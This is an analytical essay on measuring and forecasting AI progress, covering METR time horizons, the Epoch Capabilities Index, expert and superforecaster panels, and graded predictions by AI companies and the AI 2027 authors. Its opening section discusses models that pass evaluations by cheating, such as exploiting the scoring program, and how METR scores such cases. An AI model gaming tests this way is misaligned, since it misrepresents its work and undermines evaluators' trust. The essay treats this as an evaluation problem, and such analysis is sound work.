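METR has to decide how to score a model that passes a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. Software and people look for such attempts, and human reviewers decide the final score. In June 2026, the time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating that METR did not consider it robust.

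Whether cheating counts as success can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a task, of which two succeed honestly, two cheat and two fail. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure and 67% if it counts as success. The odds of success are four times higher in the second case, the same gap as between 50% and 80%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If a model with that curve cheated as often throughout the suite, the scoring decision alone could change its horizon more than tenfold.

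Counting cheating as failure seems right for a customer, who wants the work done. But it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. The best response is to publish two figures, one that counts cheating as failure and one that doesn't, and to treat a large gap between them as a finding about the model's behaviour.

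### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

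METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who had earlier criticized scaling forecasts, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

The update partly answers the complaint about unrealistic tasks, and the longer tasks address the 16-hour ceiling. But timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimated lengths, which are already the weakest part of the method. Open-ended work also needs human judges, who may disagree, and a count of zero useful designs can't show a trend.

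### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* needs no human times. It uses the scores that models have already received on many benchmarks and estimates a model's score on a given benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that best match the known scores.

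The formula has the same structure as METR's, with capability replacing the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty replacing the logarithm of the task's length. METR measures difficulty by how long people take to complete a task, while Epoch AI infers it from how well models perform.

The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, and we set its capability at 100, so the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 100. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability about 20 points higher, at 120. It scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be about 140. A new model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark then has a capability of 140, which is 40 points above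 the old model. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 2% on the hard benchmark, which anyone with access to the model could check.

The estimates in this example all depend on the middle model. If its developer had trained it specifically for the easy benchmark, it would appear too capable, the hard benchmark would appear too difficult, and the new model's lead would appear too large. Many overlapping scores reduce this risk, so Costa's advice to test enough models on both an old benchmark and its replacement applies here too.

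The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. If a model improves greatly at mathematics and not at all at writing, its score still rises, by an amount that depends on how many of the benchmarks test mathematics.

### Faster growth since 2024

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies about eight points a year in the earlier period. The claim depends on whether two straight lines that meet at some date fit the record scores better than one line does. Two lines will always fit at least as well, because they can bend to follow chance variation in the data, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce. The date of the bend also shouldn't shift much when one or two models are removed.

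METR's time horizons also grew faster after 2024, which supports the claim. The two measures use different tests but cover many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

Growth on the index seems to have been fairly steady since then. The Russian technology news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figure as 14 points a year since late 2024, and says that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The periods and versions differ, so the higher figure is weak evidence of a further speed-up.

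Anthropic's version of the index shows a much larger change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks and found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. If that is right, the speed-up isn't evidence that bigger training runs are working.

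Outsiders can't check this finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the models are unreleased, so nobody else can test them. Anthropic may really have sped up more than OpenAI, or the two companies' versions of the index may measure different things.

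### What a point is worth

Critics of capability indexes note that a point on the ECI, unlike an hour, has no familiar meaning. The formula doesn't determine the scale, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Somebody has to choose the zero and the size of a point, as with a temperature scale.

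So a model with 160 points isn't "twice as capable" as one with 80. A claim that growth has doubled is still meaningful, because changing the zero or the size of a point affects both periods equally. But that claim depends on the S-shaped formula, and under another curve the same scores might show less acceleration or none.

The points are easier to interpret when converted back into test scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, progress of 14 points a year would raise a score of 50% to about 80% after one year and about 94% after two, when the benchmark would be close to saturation.

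Some forecasters instead convert index points into METR's hours. Naam reconstructs one such conversion, which gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, more than 100 times what OpenAI's internal records suggest. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and couldn't reliably measure even a 50% horizon above 16 hours, so the 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from the index rather than measured.

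### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Even if METR's figures were exactly right, they could belong to more than one kind of trend. Exponential growth multiplies the horizon by the same factor in each period. An S-curve starts in the same way, bends, and levels off at a ceiling. If E is the horizon on the exponential path and K is the ceiling, the simplest S-curve gives

H = E / (1 + E/K)

When E is much smaller than K, the denominator is close to one and the two curves almost coincide. The table compares, in hours, an exponential path that doubles every four months with S-curves that have ceilings of a working week and a working month.

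| | Start | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| S-curve, ceiling 160 hours | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11 | 21 | 37 | 60 |
| S-curve, ceiling 40 hours | 2.8 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 15 | 22 | 28 |

When the exponential path reaches a time horizon of 12 hours, about where METR put Opus 4.6, the lower S-curve is at 9.2 hours. That gap is smaller than the change in METR's estimate when it left out its public tasks. A year later, the exponential gives 96 hours and the S-curve 28.

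*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper from February 2026, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the point of fastest growth had already passed. Its purpose was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than six hours above Opus 4.5's. Gains should tend to shrink after an S-curve's point of fastest growth, but this gain was larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. That counts against the paper's conclusion, though the intervals around METR's estimates are too wide to rule it out.

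METR says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing, and argues that a logistic curve (an S-curve) is therefore a poor fit. It also points out that when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second argument is better, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits early data about as well as an exponential does, so a good exponential fit can't rule out a later slowdown.

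The data also provide little evidence about growth faster than exponential. METR sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, which would mean the doubling time must eventually shrink. But it says there is little data on how quickly the doubling time would shrink, and that forecasts which assume such growth are highly sensitive to that rate.

A slowdown on METR's chart could also come from saturation, since models with true horizons of 200 and 400 hours may both pass nearly everything in a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours. To recognise a real ceiling, METR needs tasks well beyond the point where the curve bends. If the ceiling were 160 hours, the S-curve would not fall to half the value of the exponential until the model's horizon reached 80 hours, or two working weeks.

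## Forecasts by panels, surveys and prediction platforms

METR's data fit both continued exponential growth and an approaching ceiling, so any prediction depends partly on judgement. Several organisations collect such judgements as forecasts, and some later publish how the forecasts turned out.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, we need a probability, a date and a resolution rule, which states in advance what outcome will count as the forecast coming true. "AI will soon outdo mathematicians" has none of these. "There is a 10% chance that an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025" has a probability and a date, but it still needs a rule for whether solving the same problems to gold-medal standard counts, because AI systems don't enter the contest as students do.

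The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Organisers average the scores over many questions.

Forecasters get the best score, on average, by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. A person who believes 30% but says 10% to look bold can expect a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21.

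Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 events, about ten should happen. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. When half of all events happen, someone who always says 50% has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says either 90% or 10%, and is right nine times out of ten, is equally well calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.09, because those forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

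The Olympiad question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran in 2022 for 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or another subject, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to gold-level performance by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

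The superforecasters' Brier score was therefore (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Both were far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. If no system had succeeded, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, close to the perfect score of 0.

The experts had given the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so someone who began with equal trust in both views should now favour the experts' by 3.7 to 1. A single bad score doesn't prove bad judgement, however, since an event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 times.

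### Results of the 2022 tournament

Participants also underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The experts had given the results that models achieved a probability of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY. The superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively.

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. So their errors on AI don't seem to come from a general belief that technology moves slowly.

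When the institute scored the tournament, only 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. On those 38, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

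The choice of questions helped the algorithms somewhat, because many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, the result suggests that when a panel of experts forecasts a benchmark score, readers can usefully extend the recent trend by hand and ask what the experts know that justifies a different answer.

### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in summer 2025 and collects new forecasts every month. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, together with 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions.

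Enough time has passed to compare some of the panel's forecasts with results. Two of the comparisons below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The others come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer, joined the panel in August 2025 and later graded his own forecasts alongside other people's.

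| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
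| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every forecast in the table was too low or seems likely to be, but some of the misses are stronger evidence than others.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the hard set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey the four top models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. The median expert's forecast was therefore about two problems (14%) for 2026 and five (33%) by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast almost at once, but by solving three more problems than the panel expected for 2026. The benchmark's organisers also change the problems over time. The institute says the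 question will resolve at 33% or higher whatever happens on later sets, so changes in difficulty could raise the final figure but not lower it.

The 94% on FrontierMath comes from the problem set that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, not the one forecasters knew. But Todd's forecast had already failed by then, because models had passed 32% a year before his deadline.

The time-horizon forecast is more informative because we can work out the rate of progress it implies. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's average since 2019. At the faster rate METR has measured since 2023, the horizon would reach nearly six hours, as Todd forecast. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, while the survey was still open, and that one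 model accounted for almost all the progress the panel expected by December.

The panel's longer-range answers imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is slightly more than one doubling beyond 3.4 hours, and reaching it would take about nine more months at the rate the experts expected for 2026. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

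Superforecasters were more cautious than experts about AI in the 2022 tournament, but on this question they expected faster progress. Members of each group also disagree widely, which the averages don't show. LEAP asked its experts whether AI will help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a spread from 81% on the optimistic side to 30% on the sceptical side.

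AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, runs a yearly survey in which volunteers forecast benchmark scores and company revenue for the end of the year. Forecasters build a track record faster on these questions than on questions about 2040. The questions still need precise rules, such as whether partners' sales count towards OpenAI's revenue.

### Dates for general AI, and how the wording changes them

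Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, producing the longest series of forecasts about human-level AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The earlier surveys had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts found its respondents.

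AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, the combined answer in the latest round was 2098.

The two answers seem inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job soon afterwards. Yet the dates are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts doesn't fully know why. A large gap also appears in the 2023 round, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all jobs. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing how the question is framed can move the date by 10 to 15 years, even within one definition.

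Each survey respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that researchers must then fit a full probability curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

Wording sometimes matters less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four different questions about the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome got similar answers. But the five-year shift between the last two survey rounds is small compared with the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks. Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than any single forecast date, because AI Impacts can keep the wording the same while the respondents and their views change.

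LEAP defines AGI more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

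The 2050 date depends on that condition. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would put the 50% date some years later.

People may still disagree about whether AGI exists when the deadline arrives, so the organisers name a judge in advance. For one question in the 2022 tournament, the judge is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the state of AI.

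This caused a misunderstanding in LEAP's first report, which said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, showed that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer to the institute's question is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

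One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means. The institute corrected its wording. It also defended the question, arguing that a forecast of the panel's vote can be checked in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to include such questions, and titotal suggests also asking for the expert's own probability.

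Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into a community prediction, relies more on detailed written criteria. Sarma and colleagues report that its dates for general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even under criteria that include robotics. No date for general AI on any of these platforms has been tested yet, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

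### What the misses show

Most groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and the error was largest in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians may take years to validate the proof, but Todd cites reports that AI has solved hundreds of other open problems.

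Counting the misses makes them look more conclusive than they are, because many have the same cause. Take the superforecasters' probabilities for the Olympiad and the three benchmarks in 2022. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. But faster progress in language models would make all four more likely together. At the other extreme, if Olympiad gold always came with the other three results, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The first figure would be devastating for the superforecasters, while the second would be an ordinary miss.

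Any list of AI forecasts provides less evidence than its length suggests if the errors are positively correlated. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.6, that comes to 1.6. Todd's explanation of his errors suggests the correlation is high. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, many of his forecasts were too low at once.

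The date of grading also affects how many forecasts are counted as too low or too high. A forecast for the end of 2026 can turn out too low in May, but nobody can show it was too high until the year is over. Todd published his grades in October, so this effect biased them towards finding that people had been too cautious. He notes that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

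Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd reports that most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none have appeared. This is reassuring about their judgement, but the test was easy, since always predicting no change would also have been right.

People who expect AGI soon argue that we should move the panels' dates earlier because of these errors. If researchers expected a mathematical breakthrough in 2054 and it came around 2026, their 2042 date for machines that can do every task may also be far too late. The surveyed researchers have already brought that date forward by 19 years over four rounds.

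One counterargument is that part of the error comes from how test scores behave. Todd says he hadn't fully allowed for the way percentages understate progress near zero, so he expected low scores to rise more slowly than they did. That mistake affects forecasts of percentages, but not necessarily forecasts of when AI will be able to run a company's accounts. AGI also has to handle the messier work that benchmarks mostly leave out. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. That finding concerns risks rather than dates for AGI, but it is a reason not to assume that people who do well on short-range questions are right about distant ones.

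The forecast errors justify a modest adjustment. A forecaster who relied on the slower trend before 2024 should now expect faster progress on tests, and should move an AGI date earlier to the extent that it depended on that trend. The size of that shift also depends on how well test results carry over to ordinary work, which none of the resolved benchmark questions measure.

### AI systems as forecasters

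AI systems now forecast about as well as a typical online crowd but worse than the best human forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. Their Brier scores appeared better than the crowd's but were significantly worse than the experts'. A later review of Metaculus results, *AI forecasting in 2026*, puts models close to the community prediction but still behind professional forecasters. In the site's spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals beat the top automated forecasters over a set of 99 questions (*FutureEval Spring results*).

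The size of the remaining gap between superforecasters and AI is disputed. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. *The copier line*, an analysis of data from August 2026, notes that the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved questions and calculates an adjusted score of about 0.060.

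Few of those questions are about progress in AI or science. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that subject in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, which covers 4,760 scientific advances from eight disciplines. They asked six models whether particular advances would happen after the models' training data ended. None got more than 53% right, whereas answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The models were much better at choosing the method behind an advance from four options, and GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time.

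When Wu and colleagues asked for dates, all six models guessed too late on average, by between five months and three years. This resembles the human errors, but the choice of events exaggerates it, because the questions about dates covered only advances that researchers had published by March 2026. Even a sensible forecaster will tend to guess late on such a list, since it leaves out everything that took longer than expected. AI forecasts of AI progress therefore need to be checked against a simple extension of the trend, as human forecasts do.

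### Forecasts about scaling itself

Almost all these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do rather than why. A prediction that a model will score 90% on a benchmark by 2030 could come true because of more compute, a better training method or a corrected answer key. An accurate record on such questions therefore doesn't show that the forecaster understands scaling.

The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did ask about the cause, and 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. But nobody can score that answer, because the reported result has no deadline and both sides could claim to be right if AGI came from a mixture of larger training runs and new methods.

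A more recent poll shows why opinions about scaling and expectations about dates need separate questions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In it, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. Yet 66% thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the respondents must think both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it is already here or less than five years away.

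The Cybernews sample is small and the two polls asked different questions, so comparing the 52.4% with the earlier 76% doesn't show that researchers have become more confident in scaling. "Current methods" is also vague. One researcher may count the next improvement in reinforcement learning as part of current methods while another calls it a breakthrough, even if they expect the same thing to happen.

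A scoreable forecast about scaling would be conditional. For example, a forecaster could give the probability that a model will score at least ten points higher than its predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index if its developer uses ten times as much compute, and a separate probability if the developer uses the same amount. The difference between the two would show how much the forecaster thinks the extra compute raises the chance of that gain. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts to show officials how different investment choices might change the outcome.

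A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Even then, the result wouldn't isolate the effect of compute, because a developer that uses ten times as much will probably change its methods too. Marin's registered predictions of loss come closest to avoiding these problems, because the project fixed the recipe and the compute in advance. To score a forecast about a commercial model, someone would first have to establish how much compute the developer used.

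## Predictions by AI companies, scenario writers and sceptics

Most people hear about AI's future from a chief executive, a widely shared scenario or a well-known critic. These predictions rarely state a probability or a rule for deciding whether they came true, but we can still grade them one at a time. For each one we need the exact wording, the date, the test that the wording implies, the outcome, and who judged it. Grading a few predictions can't establish anyone's accuracy, but it shows how often a definite-sounding prediction is hard to grade.

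### Amodei on code written by AI

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that within twelve months it might write "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how to design it.

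The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. The test is less clear, because Amodei didn't say whether he meant Anthropic's code or everyone's, or how to measure a share of code. He later called the prediction "absolutely true". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, judged it "probably false in a straightforward sense" even if he meant only Anthropic's code.

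The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot about the prediction. The chatbot graded it F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, though this was a summary of surveys rather than a measurement. The site also spoke to a software founder who wouldn't have been surprised if AI wrote, or at least first drafted, 90% of the code for the visible parts of websites and apps. The share evidently depends heavily on which code one counts.

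Anthropic's own figures for how much of its code AI writes also seem inconsistent. In January 2026 the head of its coding product, Boris Cherny, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put AI's share of merged code, the code that engineers accept into the shared product, at over 80% in May. The share probably didn't fall in those four months, so either the two figures count different things or Cherny was rounding up.

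On the merged-code measure, Anthropic apparently hadn't reached 90% eight months after the first deadline. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei correctly predicted a very large change, even though he got the date wrong.

Amodei judges his own forecasts leniently. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", a margin so wide that a six-month forecast could hardly fail. Anthropic has also predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to be clearly proved wrong by the middle of that year, and notes that Anthropic never made clear how probable it thought the outcome was.

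### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, quotes him as saying that the company might fail completely at the 2028 goal. He gave no probability, so neither success nor failure could show that he had misjudged the odds.

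OpenAI's *Research acceleration* declared the first goal met on 6 September 2026. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reached its goal on time by that definition and its own measurements. But OpenAI also set the goal, wrote the definition and collected the data, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

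The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help counts as "direction". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Someone who pictures an intern working alone for several days would say OpenAI had missed its goal. OpenAI deserves credit for naming a date in advance and publishing figures that critics can use against it. For the 2028 goal, it could also publish the tasks and the required success rate beforehand, and have someone outside the company judge the results.

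### AI 2027 and the year in its title

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI agents take over coding and then AI research during 2027. Each generation of models then helps build a better one, a runaway process that the authors call an intelligence explosion.

Many readers took 2027 as the date by which the authors thought this would probably happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of them, explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. The other authors had later medians. The post suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving that quickly or faster.

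The most likely year (the mode) is the single year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Take a forecaster with these invented probabilities:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in that year | 10% | 25% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance by the end of it | 10% | 35% | 53% | 65% | 73% | |

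The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for the event, but sees a 65% chance that it won't have happened by the end of that year. The median falls in 2028. Forecasts of new technology usually have this shape, because an event can't come earlier than today but can be delayed for decades.

The scenario makes enough specific claims about benchmarks, revenue and data centres for people to grade it before 2027. In February 2026 its writers estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had predicted. Second Thoughts objected that this average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The writers' estimate for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' own work, was 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

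This is a serious objection, because the whole scenario depends on uplift, and high revenue and large data centres won't cause an intelligence explosion if AI barely speeds up AI research. Revenue has meanwhile overtaken the scenario. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. He puts the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Naam reaches nearly the opposite verdict, because the scenario's 80% time horizons are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google record in their own work.

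These grades barely contradict one another, because each grader measured something different. A scenario's overall percentage depends on how the grader weights each part, so readers should look first at the grade for the part that the rest of the scenario relies on.

### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times and changed its milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

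| Date of forecast | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 (Kokotajlo's mode), 2028 (his median) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 (the team's model), late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

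The May 2031 date comes from a Japanese trade article, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), which also gives July 2034 for superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the new model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before it can do all the coding.

Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates earlier again. New models had continued METR's faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a judgement about what the milestone requires rather than a measurement, and at a steady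 four-month doubling time it alone makes the date about six months earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed the dates but added forecasts based on uplift and revenue. They admitted that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would amount to an automated coder.

### The update of 10 November 2026

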